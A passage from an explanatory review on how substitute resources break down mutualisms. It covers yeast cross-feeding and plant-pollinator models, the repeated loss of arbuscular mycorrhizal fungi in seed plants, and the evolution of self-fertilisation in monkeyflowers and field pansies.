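The Trp− strain can survive without its partner once the tryptophan supply reaches 0.120, but it is better off alone only above about 0.17. At a supply of 0.23, it would reach a density of 0.24 alone and 0.18 with its partner. The partner still provides extra tryptophan, but not enough to make up for the room it takes.

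In this model, the partners harm each other by competing for shared resources, so the harm depends on how similar their needs are. The yeast strains are almost genetically identical and compete for nearly everything. When Hoek and colleagues reduced the overlap in the model, mutualism persisted over a wider range of supply and some of the later outcomes disappeared. *MIT News' A mutual breakdown* gives ants and acacias as an example of partners whose needs may differ too much for a rich environment to cause complete collapse. The same reasoning applies to a plant and its AM fungus, where the plant's main loss is the carbon it supplies to the fungus.

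### A change of circumstances, not of the yeast

No strain abandoned its partner in this experiment. The researchers used the same strains at every level of supply, and each run lasted about a week, or roughly 23 doublings. Both strains kept overproducing an amino acid for the other, even where they did worse together. Abandonment would require getting away from the partner, which neither strain could do in a shaken culture. The experiment shows that a substitute can remove the need for a partner and then make the partner a burden.

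The same sequence runs in reverse when the supply falls, provided both strains are still present, but a return to partnership may not be easy. Hoek and colleagues started cultures of many sizes and mixtures at the low supply at which each strain needed the other. Those that began too small or too unbalanced died out, although larger cultures survived in the same medium.

The team also simulated the arrival of other strains. One made both amino acids but grew more slowly, and another made neither and grew faster. The self-sufficient strain took over when the supply was low. The strain that made neither did best when the supply was high, and at intermediate levels the original pair resisted both. In the model, a plentiful substitute therefore favours organisms that stop supplying others and live off their surroundings, while scarcity favours those that make everything themselves. Experiments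 with bacteria have tested whether such independence evolves.

A rich supply does not always help both partners equally. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling microbial cross-feeding at intermediate scale portrays community dynamics and species coexistence*, modelled two strains of *E. coli*, one unable to make lysine and the other unable to make leucine. Adding amino acids again turned mutualism into parasitism, competition, or a relation in which one strain suffers and the other is unaffected. Extra leucine eventually eliminated the strain that needed lysine. Extra lysine only made the strain that needed leucine rarer, because that strain could live on leucine released by its competitor.

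The first of these results is less certain than the second. When the leucine supply is high, glucose limits both strains, and the strain that needs leucine wins because the model gives it a lower death rate. Liao and colleagues fitted the model to data that only loosely constrained both death rates. The results still suggest that replacing one partner's service can endanger that partner, depending on what else it lives on.

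### When investment in the partner evolves

An organism can also respond to a poorer bargain over generations, by evolving to put less into the exchange. Weinbach, Loeuille and Rohr (2022), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics further weakens mutualistic interaction and coexistence under population decline*, modelled this with a plant and a pollinator whose numbers are falling. The plant can also reproduce or spread without the pollinator, so it has a substitute from the start. Their equations for the pollinator's density A and the plant's density P are:

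dA/dt = A(r_A − c_A·A + αγ_P·P)

dP/dt = P(r_P − c_P·P + αγ_A·A)

Here r_A and r_P are the growth rates that the species would have without each other. The terms with c represent competition within each species, and the terms with γ represent what each gains from the other. Both gains depend on α, the plant's attractiveness to pollinators, which covers traits such as the number of flowers and the amount of nectar. Attractiveness uses energy that the plant could have put into growing or reproducing by itself, so r_P falls as α rises:

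r_P = (1 − (α/α_max)^s)^(1/s)

The exponent s sets the shape of this trade-off. When s is greater than 1, a little attractiveness costs the plant very little, and each further increase costs more. Natural selection pushes attractiveness towards the level at which the cost of a small increase equals its benefit, γ_A·A, which is proportional to the number of pollinators.

For example, suppose s is 2 and there are enough pollinators for γ_A·A·α_max to equal 1. Selection then favours attractiveness at 71% of its maximum. If half the pollinators disappear, it favours 45%. The plant then feeds the remaining pollinators less, which reduces their numbers further and lowers the favoured level again.

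The outcome of this process depends on whether the pollinator can live without the plant. If it can, r_A is positive, and attractiveness settles at an intermediate level when s is above 1. If it cannot, r_A is negative, and the outcome may depend on initial attractiveness. If attractiveness starts above a threshold, it still settles at an intermediate level. If it starts below the threshold, it evolves to zero and the pollinator dies out, which biologists call "evolutionary murder". Both species would have survived in the same environment without evolution.

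Better conditions for pollinators can therefore come too late to save the partnership. It recovers if conditions improve while the plant is still attractive enough, but once attractiveness has fallen too far, the plant keeps evolving away from the partnership despite the improvement. If the pollinator gains more from the exchange than the plant does, conditions can deteriorate further before this happens.

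These results depend heavily on the shape of the trade-off. When s is below 1, no intermediate level of investment is stable, so the plant evolves to invest either as much as it can or nothing. When s is between 1 and 2, the partnership lasts only if the pollinator can live without the plant. Biologists can rarely tell which case applies because, as Weinbach and colleagues acknowledge, the shape of such trade-offs is extremely difficult to measure in living organisms.

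Other assumptions also limit the model. Only the plant evolves, it reproduces asexually, and it cannot attract pollinators without rewarding them. The plant's gain from pollinators never levels off, so the model leaves out the effect behind the leaving threshold, which is that a service loses value as more of it becomes available. The model also leaves out harm from inbreeding. Weinbach and colleagues cite earlier work by Lepers and others that included this harm, in which the plant could go extinct after losing its pollinator. A plant that evolves away from its pollinator may therefore die out, which is not abandonment in the full sense.

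Billiard (2021), in *Doomed by your partner*, recommended the work as a proof of concept but found it hard to judge how far it applies to real plants and pollinators, because the model includes few of their specific features. But evolution may also strengthen a mutualism and help both species persist, according to *Graphical Approach of the Interplay of Eco‐Evolutionary Dynamics and Coexistence*.

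### How a substitute changes the terms before anyone leaves

In the examples so far, what the partner receives in return has been fixed, or only one side has adjusted. If both sides can adjust, a substitute may change the terms of the exchange without ending the partnership. An organism's outside option is what it would get by leaving. In *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, Cant (2010) explains when that option affects how two animals divide the gains from cooperating.

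Suppose a partnership produces 10 units of benefit and two equally strong bargainers would take 5 each. If one finds a substitute that would give it 3 units if it left, it still does better by staying, so its threat to leave isn't credible and the division doesn't change. If the substitute is worth 6, it does better by leaving than by accepting 5. The other partner then does best to concede 6 and keep 4, provided it would get less than 4 on its own. If it would get 2 on its own, it can concede up to 8 without becoming worse off than if the partnership ended. Once the substitute is worth more than 8, no division gives both partners at least as much as they would get apart, and the partnership ends.

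Under the outside option principle in economics, a substitute matters only if it is worth more than the organism would get by bargaining with its partner. As a substitute improves, it may therefore have no visible effect at first, then worsen the partner's terms, and only later end the relationship.

This account assumes that the organism must leave its partner to use the substitute. But a plant can take up free phosphorus from the soil while still trading with its fungus. Such a substitute reduces what the partner's service adds, so the partner's terms can worsen from the beginning. In the invented nutrient example, if supplying a unit costs the partner 0.02 and the two sides split the gain equally, the price is 0.26 with no free supply and about 0.09 with one free unit.

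The partnership also lasts longer if the price can fall. With the price fixed at 0.1, leaving was the better option above a free supply of 1.70. If the partner can keep lowering its price until it barely covers its own costs, trade can continue until the free supply reaches about 5.6, although the partner gets less and less from it.

### Whether real organisms respond to outside options

Bargaining requires each side to respond to what the other does during the relationship. *Genotypic variation in resource exchange, use, and production traits* reports that, in legumes and rhizobia, the amount of nitrogen exchanged for carbon varied with the combination of plant and bacterial genotypes. Bargaining could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because some bacteria suit some plants better than others.

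The best evidence on threats to leave comes from animals. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off other fish, known as its clients, but prefers to eat the clients' tissue. In laboratory experiments, researchers replaced the clients with plastic plates carrying two kinds of food. Cleaners quickly learned to leave the preferred food alone if taking it made the plate move away. On the reef, a client can often find another cleaner, so its threat to leave is believable because it loses little by leaving.

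An experiment on another fish, the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, tests the effect of a better outside option more directly. Some adults of this species help a breeding pair instead of breeding themselves. Cant reports that helpers reduced their effort when they were given opportunities to breed independently. The helpers and breeders belong to the same species, so this is not a mutualism as defined here, but the helpers responded to the alternative as the theory predicts.

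In other animals that breed in groups, the threat to leave seems to have little effect. Two experiments, one on a social bee and one on a cichlid, changed the options outside the group and found no change in how members shared reproduction. A subordinate may have few places to go and may inherit a breeding position if it waits. Cant concludes that a threat's effectiveness depends on its impact, its accuracy, and whether the other animal perceives it. An organism is therefore unlikely to get better terms from its partner if the substitute is hard to reach or the partner cannot detect it.

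When organisms can choose between many partners offering the same service, the alternatives can affect the terms for everyone. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, compare such situations to markets and argue that the mere possibility of choosing another partner can discourage cheating, which is important because other species have no courts to enforce a contract. But *Game theory in biology* notes that easy switching can also help a cheat exploit one partner after another, unless switching is costly or the partners become better at detecting cheats.

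Some partners have lost most of their alternatives. Bullhorn acacias are defended by *Pseudomyrmex* ants, which they feed with nectar containing almost no sucrose, the sugar that most other ants look for. The ants can no longer digest sucrose, so they depend on the tree's nectar. The tree's leaves lack the defensive alkaloids found in other acacias. Hammerstein and Noë suggest that the tree changed its nectar first, which kept other ants away, and then lost its chemical defences once the ants protected it. A new source of food or defence may no longer be enough for either partner, because the ants cannot digest ordinary nectar and the tree would have to replace a defence it no longer makes.

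## Plants that stopped relying on mycorrhizal fungi

In theory, a substitute can make a partner not worth keeping. Seed plants are a good group for checking how often lineages have left a partner and whether they needed a substitute to survive, because they have dropped AM fungi many times, in branches separated by millions of years of evolution. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, estimated that seed plants have lost the fungi about 25 times, and concluded that a loss lasted only where the plants had another way to get nutrients. More recent work supports much of these findings, but some plants may have lived without either the fungi or a known replacement for about 90 million years.

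Werner and colleagues counted a loss only if a plant lineage had given up all AM fungi and survived. They excluded plants that dropped the fungi temporarily on rich soil. They also excluded plants that dropped some AM fungi but kept others, so they treat 25 losses as a lower bound.

### Inferring losses from living species

Biologists use ancestral state reconstruction to estimate the traits of extinct ancestors from those of their living descendants. The method requires a family tree whose branch lengths represent time and a record of whether each living species has the trait. Suppose nine of ten related species have AM fungi and one does not. The simplest history is that their common ancestor had the fungi and one branch lost them, since any history that starts without the fungi requires more changes.

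A statistical model includes all the possible histories, not only the simplest. It has one rate at which lineages lose the fungi and another at which they gain them, both chosen to make the pattern in living species as probable as possible. The model then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each ancestor had the fungi.

The basic model uses one rate of loss and one rate of gain for the whole tree, which is unrealistic if some groups almost never lose their fungi and others lose them easily. Werner and colleagues therefore used a hidden rate model, which sorts lineages into several classes with different rates of loss and gain. A lineage can move from one class to another as it evolves. The researchers inferred the classes from how the trait varies in different parts of the tree, because the classes can't be observed directly.

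The team compared versions of the model with one to five classes. Adding classes lets a model fit the data more closely even when the extra classes mean nothing, so the team used a score called AICc, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. Three classes scored best at 2,461, narrowly ahead of four at 2,463. Five classes scored 2,474, two scored 2,598 and one scored 3,231.

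### About 25 losses

The data covered 3,736 species from 230 families, with their fungal status taken from published reports and existing databases. The three classes differed clearly in how often those reports recorded AM fungi:

| Class of lineage | Species | Share of reports that record AM fungi, in the median species |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps AM fungi | 2,616 | 100% |
| Changes easily | 829 | 16.7% |
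| Stays without AM fungi | 291 | 0% |

The common ancestor of living seed plants almost certainly had arbuscular mycorrhizal (AM) fungi (99.6% probability), and most of its descendants have kept them for more than 350 million years.

The family tree is an estimate, so the team repeated the reconstruction on 100 alternative trees. The median number of losses was 25.4, with a standard deviation of 7.73. The true number could therefore easily be below 20 or above 30, even before allowing for errors in the records.

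### Four states and the movements between them

The team then recorded which species had another way to get the nutrients that AM fungi supply. It found other root partners in 820 species, and feeding strategies that need no partner in 109. Combining this record with the one for AM fungi gives four possible states:

| State | Stability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AM fungi only | High | Most seed plants |
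| AM fungi and an alternative | Lower than with only one of them | Species that host both AM and ectomycorrhizal fungi |
| An alternative only | High | Pines |
| Neither | Low | Some plants of the cabbage order, Brassicales |

A lineage in any of the four states can change in two ways, by gaining or losing the fungi or by gaining or losing an alternative, so there are eight rates. If the two traits evolved independently, four rates would be enough, because having an alternative would not affect how fast plants lost their fungi. The model with linked traits scored 429 points better on AICc than the independent model, and statisticians usually regard a difference of 10 as decisive. Across the 100 alternative phylogenetic trees, the difference averaged 391.

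Lineages with neither AM fungi nor the alternative source regain the fungi about ten times as fast as lineages with only the fungi lose them. If these were the only two changes possible, about one lineage in 11 would lack the fungi in the long run. These rates are per lineage in each state, so they don't mean that gains have outnumbered losses, because far more lineages have had fungi to lose than have been in a position to regain them.

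Werner and colleagues estimate that all lineages with neither their original fungi nor a substitute reached that state within the last 30 million years, whereas pines switched to other fungi more than 200 million years ago. They suggest that such lineages soon die out or take up the fungi again. The study can't easily distinguish these outcomes because its model has no term for extinction. If such lineages die out more often than others, their rarity may lead the model to overestimate how quickly they return to the fungi.

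Hosting AM fungi alongside another fungal partner may be unstable because the two supply much the same nutrients. AM fungi provide mainly phosphorus but also some nitrogen, and a plant that already gets these from another fungus gains little from supporting both. Only 131 species in the data host both AM and ectomycorrhizal fungi. Many insects, by contrast, keep an old bacterial partner after acquiring a new one, possibly because the two specialise in different tasks.

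Werner and colleagues also counted nitrogen-fixing bacteria as an alternative to AM fungi, although these bacteria don't replace the fungi's main service, supplying phosphorus. *Comparative Phylogenomics Uncovers the Impact of Symbiotic Associations on Host Genome Evolution* (Delaux, Varala and colleagues, 2014) describes lupins as legumes that have lost AM fungi but still form nodules with rhizobia. The rhizobia can supply a lupin with nitrogen, but it must get its phosphorus some other way.

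Losses and alternatives are correlated across many separate branches over hundreds of millions of years. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the environment may have favoured both changes. Carnivorous plants do well in swamps, for example, and ectomycorrhizal fungi tolerate cold. Werner and colleagues propose that such alternatives let plants compete in habitats where AM fungi work less well. If so, the AM fungi's service may have worsened as a substitute became available. Some plants may also have abandoned their AM fungi because the fungi had become parasites.

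### How the alternatives replace the fungi

Many of the plants that stopped relying on AM fungi switched to other fungal partners. Pines partner with ectomycorrhizal fungi, which form a sheath around the root tips and grow between the root's cells. In the heather family, ericoid mycorrhizal fungi form coils inside the root's outermost cells. Orchids also have their own fungal partners.

The strategies that Werner and colleagues class as abandonment work in three ways:

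- **Cluster roots** are dense groups of fine rootlets covered in root hairs, found for example in the protea family. They give the plant a large surface for taking up phosphorus and release acids that free phosphorus bound to soil particles. They are the clearest case of autonomy, because the plant does the work with its own body.
- **Carnivorous plants** trap small animals, usually with modified leaves, and absorb nutrients from their bodies. The traps are costly because they photosynthesise poorly.
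- **Parasitic plants** take nutrients from other plants or from fungi, so they are not autonomous.

Species with other root partners outnumber those with one of these strategies by 820 to 109. These counts don't show what proportion of the losses partner switching caused, because many of the 820 species still have AM fungi, and many living species can inherit a single loss from a common ancestor.

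### Which came first

The reconstruction allows for both orders of events. Some plants first acquired an alternative, after which natural selection no longer maintained the AM partnership. Others lost the fungi first and had to survive for a time without either before evolving an alternative. Only the first order matches the usual explanation, in which a substitute makes it advantageous to abandon the partner.

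Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025), in *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, found probable examples of both. They grew several species with AM fungi and little phosphate, then checked the roots after six weeks for arbuscules, the structures where plant and fungus exchange nutrients. They also searched for the genes that the partnership requires and found that 14 of 16 carnivorous genera lacked most of them.

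*Brocchinia reducta*, a carnivorous relative of the pineapple, seems to be losing its mycorrhizal fungi. One fungus formed no arbuscules in its roots, and another formed only about a dozen small, stunted arbuscules across three plants. *Brocchinia acuminata*, a relative that doesn't eat insects, formed normal arbuscules, although Montero and colleagues had only one plant to test. They infer that carnivory made the fungi less useful to *B. reducta*. The genus is about 1.9 million years old, so carnivory in it is recent.

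In the order Caryophyllales, which includes sundews and many of the world's pitcher plants, plants probably lost their mycorrhizal fungi before carnivory evolved. Montero and colleagues found almost none of the genes associated with the partnership in any member of the order they examined, carnivorous or not. They suggest that a distant ancestor lost the partnership, which left its descendants with more to gain from evolving new ways to feed, including carnivory.

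The South African shrub *Roridula gorgonias* still gets nutrients from arbuscular mycorrhizal (AM) fungi as well as from insects. It traps insects on sticky hairs but has no enzymes to digest them. A bug that lives on the plant eats the catch, and the plant absorbs nutrients from the bug's droppings. AM fungi formed arbuscules in its roots. Montero and colleagues speculate that *Roridula* still needs the fungi because it has to share its prey, so the prey would only partly replace them.

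### Losing the fungi in stages

In *Mutualism persistence and abandonment during the evolution of the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (2016), Maherali and colleagues had already reconstructed the same history on a tree of about 3,000 species. They sorted plants into four groups: those with AM fungi, those with ectomycorrhizal fungi, those with no mycorrhizal fungi, and those with a weak AM partnership, in which the fungi colonise the roots only some of the time.

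Plant lineages rarely went directly from a full arbuscular mycorrhizal partnership to none. More often, they first became weakly colonised, which Maherali and colleagues regard as a necessary step towards abandonment. But weakly colonised lineages were about ten times as likely to return to a full partnership as to lose the fungi, so weak colonisation is a poor sign that a lineage is about to abandon them.

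Werner and colleagues found a similar sequence without defining a middle stage in advance. In their model, lineages passed through the class that changes easily before reaching the class that stays without fungi. The two analyses differ mainly in emphasis, since Maherali and colleagues traced the steps by which plants lose the fungi, while Werner and colleagues asked what allows plants to persist afterwards.

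*Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (Levin and Loch-Temzelides, 2025) offers an explanation for the middle stage that involves neither cheating fungi nor a new substitute. In its model, a plant benefits more from trading with fungi as more of its neighbours do so, because a larger market gives a steadier supply. The plant does better without the fungi when the number of participants is below one threshold, better with them above a second, higher threshold, and equally well either way between the two.

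Suppose these limits are 30 and 60 plants in a population of 100 (the numbers are invented). If all 100 trade with fungi, a plant with a mutation that stops it from trading is worse off, so the partnership holds. A direct collapse would require 71 plants to stop at about the same time. But if 40 stop, neither choice is better, and further chance changes can bring the number still trading below 30. Two smaller shifts are much more likely than one large one, so the model usually passes through the middle stage.

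The model also implies that plants can get stuck without the fungi. Once no plant trades with them, a single plant that starts again gains nothing, even if all the plants would do better by trading. Levin and Loch-Temzelides designed the game to match the stages that Maherali and colleagues had described, so the match is weak evidence that real plants lose their fungi for this reason. The model's central assumption, that fungi benefit each plant more when more plants use them, is also disputable. An earlier model by Halloway and colleagues assumed the reverse when resources are limited.

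### Unreliable records and the age of the losses

Observers can easily mistake another fungus in a root for an AM fungus, or miss a real one. Werner and colleagues simulated such errors to see how much they mattered. The main conclusions hardly changed, even when a quarter of the reports of AM fungi and a quarter of the reports of their absence were wrong.

Real errors may not be spread so evenly. In *Evolutionary history of mycorrhizal symbioses and global host plant diversity*, Brundrett and Tedersoo (2018) criticised the quality of published lists of mycorrhizal plants. Montero and colleagues note that later studies keep repeating the mistakes in such lists. They reviewed the literature on Caryophyllales and found no convincing evidence of AM fungi in the order, although earlier studies had listed some of its members as hosts.

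Mistaken reports of the fungi, if concentrated in one group, could make an old loss look recent. If an ancestor lost the fungi 100 million years ago, and observers wrongly report them in a few of its descendants, a reconstruction may show that the ancestor still had them and that the other descendants lost them separately, much later. This may have happened in Brassicales, the order that includes cabbage, mustard and the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis*. Many plants in this order have neither AM fungi nor any of the alternatives listed by Werner and colleagues, who estimated that the fungi disappeared within the last 30 million years.

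Other evidence suggests a much older loss. Delaux and colleagues tested 32 species of Brassicales with an AM fungus, and only the horseradish tree, *Moringa oleifera*, was well colonised. They inferred a single loss early in the order's history, before the meadowfoam family branched off. In *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants*, Bruyant, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) cite a date of 88 to 97 million years ago for the loss in the cabbage family. They also list losses in the ancestor of Caryophyllales, 111 to 122 million years ago, and in the ancestor of sedges and rushes, about 90 million years ago. These dates assume that each group lost the fungi once, in its common ancestor, which is plausible because all the members examined lack the same genes.

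If the older dates are right, plants without a listed alternative can last much longer than the 2018 study implied. Having neither mycorrhizal fungi nor an alternative may be more stable than it seemed, or these plants may have an alternative that the study missed. A good candidate in sedges is the special roots they grow for collecting phosphate, which Montero and colleagues point out and which are similar to cluster roots. The cabbage family has no obvious substitute.

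### Arabis alpina and another fungus

*Arabis alpina*, a small member of the cabbage family, grows on mountain soils with very little available phosphorus. In *Root-associated fungal microbiota of nonmycorrhizal Arabis alpina*, Almario, Jeena and colleagues (2017) looked for fungi that might help it. They identified the fungi in its roots from their DNA and found 15 kinds in nearly all the plants. At a site in the French Alps where phosphorus was especially scarce, one of these fungi, from the order Helotiales, made up 45% of the fungal DNA sequences from wild plants' roots in one year and 23% in the next.

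The team isolated this fungus, called F229, and returned it to plants growing in sterilised soil from the same site. After 28 days, these plants' shoots weighed 52% more than those of plants given only water, and their phosphorus concentration was 61% higher. To test whether the fungus delivered the phosphorus, the researchers placed radioactive phosphorus beyond a barrier that only fungal threads could cross. The radioactivity appeared in the plants' shoots. A chemical that blocks transport inside fungal cells prevented this, which rules out leakage across the barrier.

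F229 provides the same kind of service as an AM fungus, but this doesn't show that the plant has switched partners. Almario and colleagues did not measure what the fungus gets in return, so the relationship may not be a mutualism. They also grew the plants in sterilised soil, without the many other organisms that compete with F229 in the wild.

Bruyant and colleagues ran a wider test at seven grassland sites in France, comparing 252 wild plants from seven families, three without AM fungi and four with them. Plants without AM fungi had somewhat less phosphorus in their shoots at the two poorest sites, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for how the plants were related. If the plants without AM fungi had switched to new fungal partners, their roots should have contained noticeably different fungi. Only 104 of about 8,000 fungal types differed between the two groups,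 or 51 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The team then used a machine-learning model to find the fungi whose abundance best predicted how much phosphorus a plant had accumulated. In plants without AM fungi, 24 of the 85 best predictors belonged to Helotiales. Two of these fungi more than doubled the total phosphorus in the shoots of *Arabis alpina* when added to its pots. Both also passed labelled phosphorus and nitrogen to *Arabis* and to a plant in the carnation family. A sedge benefited less, and from only one of the two fungi.

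Helotiales fungi supplied less phosphorus than a working AM partnership. Leeks received 16 times as much labelled phosphorus from an AM fungus as the non-AM plants received from the same fungus. The non-AM plants received three to five times as much from Helotiales as from the AM fungus. These ratios suggest that Helotiales supplied the non-AM plants with roughly a fifth to a third of what the AM fungus supplied to the leeks, although the comparison is between different plant species.

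Better growth doesn't prove better nutrition either. *Nutrient Availability Does Not Affect Community Assembly in Root-Associated Fungi* (2022) tested 31 root fungi, one at a time, on *Arabidopsis* given organic nutrients that it couldn't use directly. The fungi consistently improved the plants' growth, but phosphorus measurements gave no sign that the plants had absorbed more. A change in their immune response may explain the growth. The labelled phosphorus in the *Arabis* experiments is therefore stronger evidence of better nutrition than the gain in weight.

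The same Helotiales also live in the roots of neighbouring plants that have AM fungi, so Bruyant and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a switch to new partners. The ancestors of *Arabis* may already have hosted such fungi before they lost the AM partnership. In that case, the plants now rely on the phosphorus their own roots can collect and on fungi they already had, which supply less than AM fungi did.

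## Plants that stopped relying on pollinators

A pollinator brings pollen from another plant to fertilise a plant's ovules, the structures that become seeds. The seeds then combine the genes of two parents. A plant that fertilises itself can still make seeds, but without a second parent's genes. A plant that releases its pollen into the wind can produce seeds with two parents, as long as others of its species grow nearby. Plants have evolved both self-fertilisation and wind pollination many times, often because pollinators had become unreliable rather than because a better source of pollen had appeared.

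### How a flower becomes self-fertilising

About 90% of flowering plants are hermaphrodites, which make both pollen and ovules, according to Acoca-Pidolle in *Flowers are letting pollinating insects down*. Many of them still have features that prevent self-fertilisation, or selfing. Carleial, van Kleunen and Stift report in *Small reductions in corolla size and pollen* that about half of flowering plants have self-incompatibility, a molecular system for rejecting their own pollen, and that plants lose this system very frequently. In other species, the stigma, which receives pollen, sits well away from the anthers that release it. Selfing becomes easy once a plant accepts its own pollen and the gap between stigma and anthers closes.

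Selfing species also tend to have small flowers with little scent or nectar and to make fewer pollen grains per ovule, a set of traits biologists call the selfing syndrome. A plant with these traits keeps most of the resources it once used to attract insects. The traits do not have to change together. *Evolution of selfing syndrome and its influence on genetic diversity and inbreeding* describes a toadflax, *Linaria cavanillesii*, in which some plants have come to accept their own pollen without any detectable change in the flowers.

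The main disadvantage of selfing is inbreeding depression, the loss of fitness in offspring whose parents are related or are the same plant. Many harmful mutations do damage only when an individual inherits two copies, and a selfed seed can get both from its one parent. Selfing may also use up pollen that would otherwise have fertilised other plants. Tsuchimatsu and Fujii nevertheless describe the shift to selfing as one of the most common evolutionary transitions in flowering plants.

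### When selfing spreads

Suppose every plant in a population relies on pollinators, which fertilise a share p of its ovules. Breeding with other plants in this way is called outcrossing. Each seed carries one set of genes from its mother and one from its father. For every ovule it makes, the average plant passes on p sets through its own seeds and another p through pollen that fertilises its neighbours:

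outcrossing plant: p + p = 2p

Now suppose one plant has a mutation that makes it fertilise all its own ovules. It is both mother and father to its seeds, so it passes on two sets of genes in each, but inbreeding cuts the offspring's fitness by a share d. Its pollen still reaches other plants as before:

selfing plant: 2(1 − d) + p

The mutation spreads if the selfing plant passes on more:

2(1 − d) + p > 2p, or d < 1 − p/2

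Selfing can spread despite stronger inbreeding depression (d) when pollinators fertilise fewer ovules. It spreads if d is below 0.5 when pollinators fertilise every ovule, and if d is below 0.8 when they fertilise only 40%.

Selfing can spread even when it produces fewer healthy offspring than pollination does. An outcrossing plant gets p healthy offspring per ovule and a selfing plant gets the equivalent of 1 − d, so selfing produces more only if d is below 1 − p. If p is 0.4, selfing produces fewer healthy offspring once d exceeds 0.6, but it still spreads until d reaches 0.8 because each selfed offspring carries two sets of the parent's genes. With full pollination, selfing cannot produce more offspring, so any spread is due to the extra gene copies alone.

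The calculation assumes that a selfing plant exports as much pollen as an outcrossing one. If it loses a share c of its exports, the condition becomes:

d < 1 − p(1 + c)/2

A plant that exports no pollen (c = 1) gains from selfing only if d is below 1 − p, that is, if selfing gives it more successful offspring. Small flowers that insects ignore probably increase c.

A plant can also wait for pollinators and then use its own pollen to fertilise only the ovules they missed. If this does not reduce its outcrossing, it is beneficial at any d below 1, because those ovules would otherwise have been wasted. Such a plant is protected against pollinator failure but has not abandoned its pollinators.

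### Monkeyflowers without bees

The yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, is a North American wildflower that mostly outcrosses. *Pollinator loss causes rapid adaptive evolution of selfing and dramatically reduces genome-wide* (Busch, Bodbyl-Roels and colleagues, 2022) cites a field experiment in which plants open to insects averaged 33 seeds and caged plants averaged 5.9. By the measure used for other wildflowers, the monkeyflower depends on pollinators for 82% of its seeds.

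In *Rapid evolution caused by pollinator loss in Mimulus guttatus*, Bodbyl-Roels and Kelly (2011) bred four populations of this species for five generations, two with bumblebees and two without. The experiment involved about 40,000 plants, according to the BEACON Center, an American evolution research centre. When they flowered, the plants in the bumblebee treatment spent two days in a greenhouse with a colony, while the others had to fertilise themselves. Busch and colleagues continued the experiment to nine generations. The table averages their figures for the two populations in each treatment.

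| Generation | Seed per plant without bees (mg) | Seed per plant with bees (mg) | Without bees as a share of with bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 7.93 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 10.60 | 4% |
| 5 | 6.18 | 11.52 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 2.74 | 12% |
| 9 | 2.00 | 11.94 | 17% |

Seed production without bees fell sharply in the second generation, probably because these were the first plants to suffer from inbreeding. By the fifth generation, it had recovered to about half the level seen with bees. The gap between anther and stigma had narrowed, and the plants had become better at setting seed by themselves.

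The recovery was less complete than the fifth generation suggests. The populations without bees had unusually few adults that year, which gave each plant more room, and their output never again exceeded 17% of the level with bees. But the improvement was real, because the ninth generation made four times as much seed per plant as the second even though it was twice as crowded. The plants' substitute for bees was enough to sustain them, but it was much less effective.

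Wild populations might not have lasted long enough to improve. The researchers sowed the same weight of seed for every population and adjusted that weight each generation to get about 800 adults. This kept a poor harvest from shrinking the next generation, as it could in the wild.

The plants' petals did not shrink. *Deprived of pollinators, flowers evolve to do without* (2011), a post on the blog Denim and Tweed, suggests that plants in a comfortable greenhouse had little need to put fewer resources into flowers, or that selection for producing any seed at all outweighed selection for conserving resources. Tusuubira and Kelly (2024), in *Experimental evolution suggests rapid assembly of the ‘selfing syndrome’ from standing variation*, bred 20 populations for ten generations under pure outcrossing, pure selfing, or a mixture with 10% outcrossing. Flowers did become smaller under pure selfing,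 but mainly because inbred plants grow smaller flowers. The gap between anther and stigma narrowed again. The traits that directly affect selfing thus seem to evolve before plants reduce the resources they use to attract pollinators.

A modest shortage of pollinators may not be enough to start a shift to self-pollination. Fishman and Willis (2008), in *Pollen limitation and natural selection on floral characters in the yellow monkeyflower*, found that the natural shortage of pollen in a wild population favoured neither more attractive flowers nor traits that help self-pollination. Selection differed only in plants with a severe shortage, in a way that might explain how related species evolved self-pollination.

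Pollinators can also fail by pollinating poorly. Gervasi and Schiestl (2017), in *Real-time divergent evolution in plants driven by pollinators*, bred *Brassica rapa*, a relative of cabbage, using either bumblebees or hoverflies as pollinators. Plants pollinated by bumblebees evolved more fragrant flowers. Those pollinated by hoverflies became shorter, produced less of some scents, and set more seed by self-pollination. A plant that switches to a worse pollinator may therefore evolve to rely less on pollinators.

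### Field pansies near Paris

The field pansy, *Viola arvensis*, grows as a weed in European farmland and fertilises some of its seeds itself. Samson Acoca-Pidolle, Pierre-Olivier Cheptou and colleagues at Montpellier compared pansies from four sites around Paris with plants grown from seeds that botanical conservatories had collected there between 1992 and 2001. Acoca-Pidolle, Gauthier and Cheptou, in *Changes in pollen production, pollen heteromorphism and ovule production with increased selfing*, give the selfing rates, which the team had estimated from genetic markers:

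| Site | First sample | Selfing rate then (95% interval) | Selfing rate in 2021 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commeny | 2001 | 0.74 (0.57–0.85) | 0.89 (0.66–1) |
| Crouy | 1993 | 0.66 (0.46–0.79) | 0.70 (0.55–0.80) |
| Guernes | 2000 | 0.44 (0.22–0.64) | 0.80 (0.71–0.88) |
| Lhuys | 1992 | 0.33 (0.09–0.48) | 0.88 (0.78–0.95) |

The average rate rose from 0.54 to 0.82. Most of the increase came from Guernes and Lhuys, the only sites where the two intervals do not overlap. The rate hardly changed at Crouy.

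A plant population's selfing rate can rise without the plants evolving. In this species, a flower's own pollen competes on the stigma with pollen that insects bring. If insects bring q grains for each of the flower's own, and all grains are equally likely to fertilize an ovule, the selfing rate is 1/(1 + q). When q falls from 1 to 0.25, the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Scarcer insects could therefore have produced the whole increase seen in the pansies.

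The evidence of evolution comes from changes in the flowers. The team first grew one generation from both old and new seeds in the same conditions, to remove the effects of the seeds' age and the mother plants' surroundings, and then measured the offspring. *Wildflowers increasingly doing without insect pollinators*, a statement from the French research organisation CNRS, reports that the modern flowers were 10% smaller, made 20% less nectar and received fewer pollinator visits. The plants' overall size had not changed, according to The New York Times (2024).

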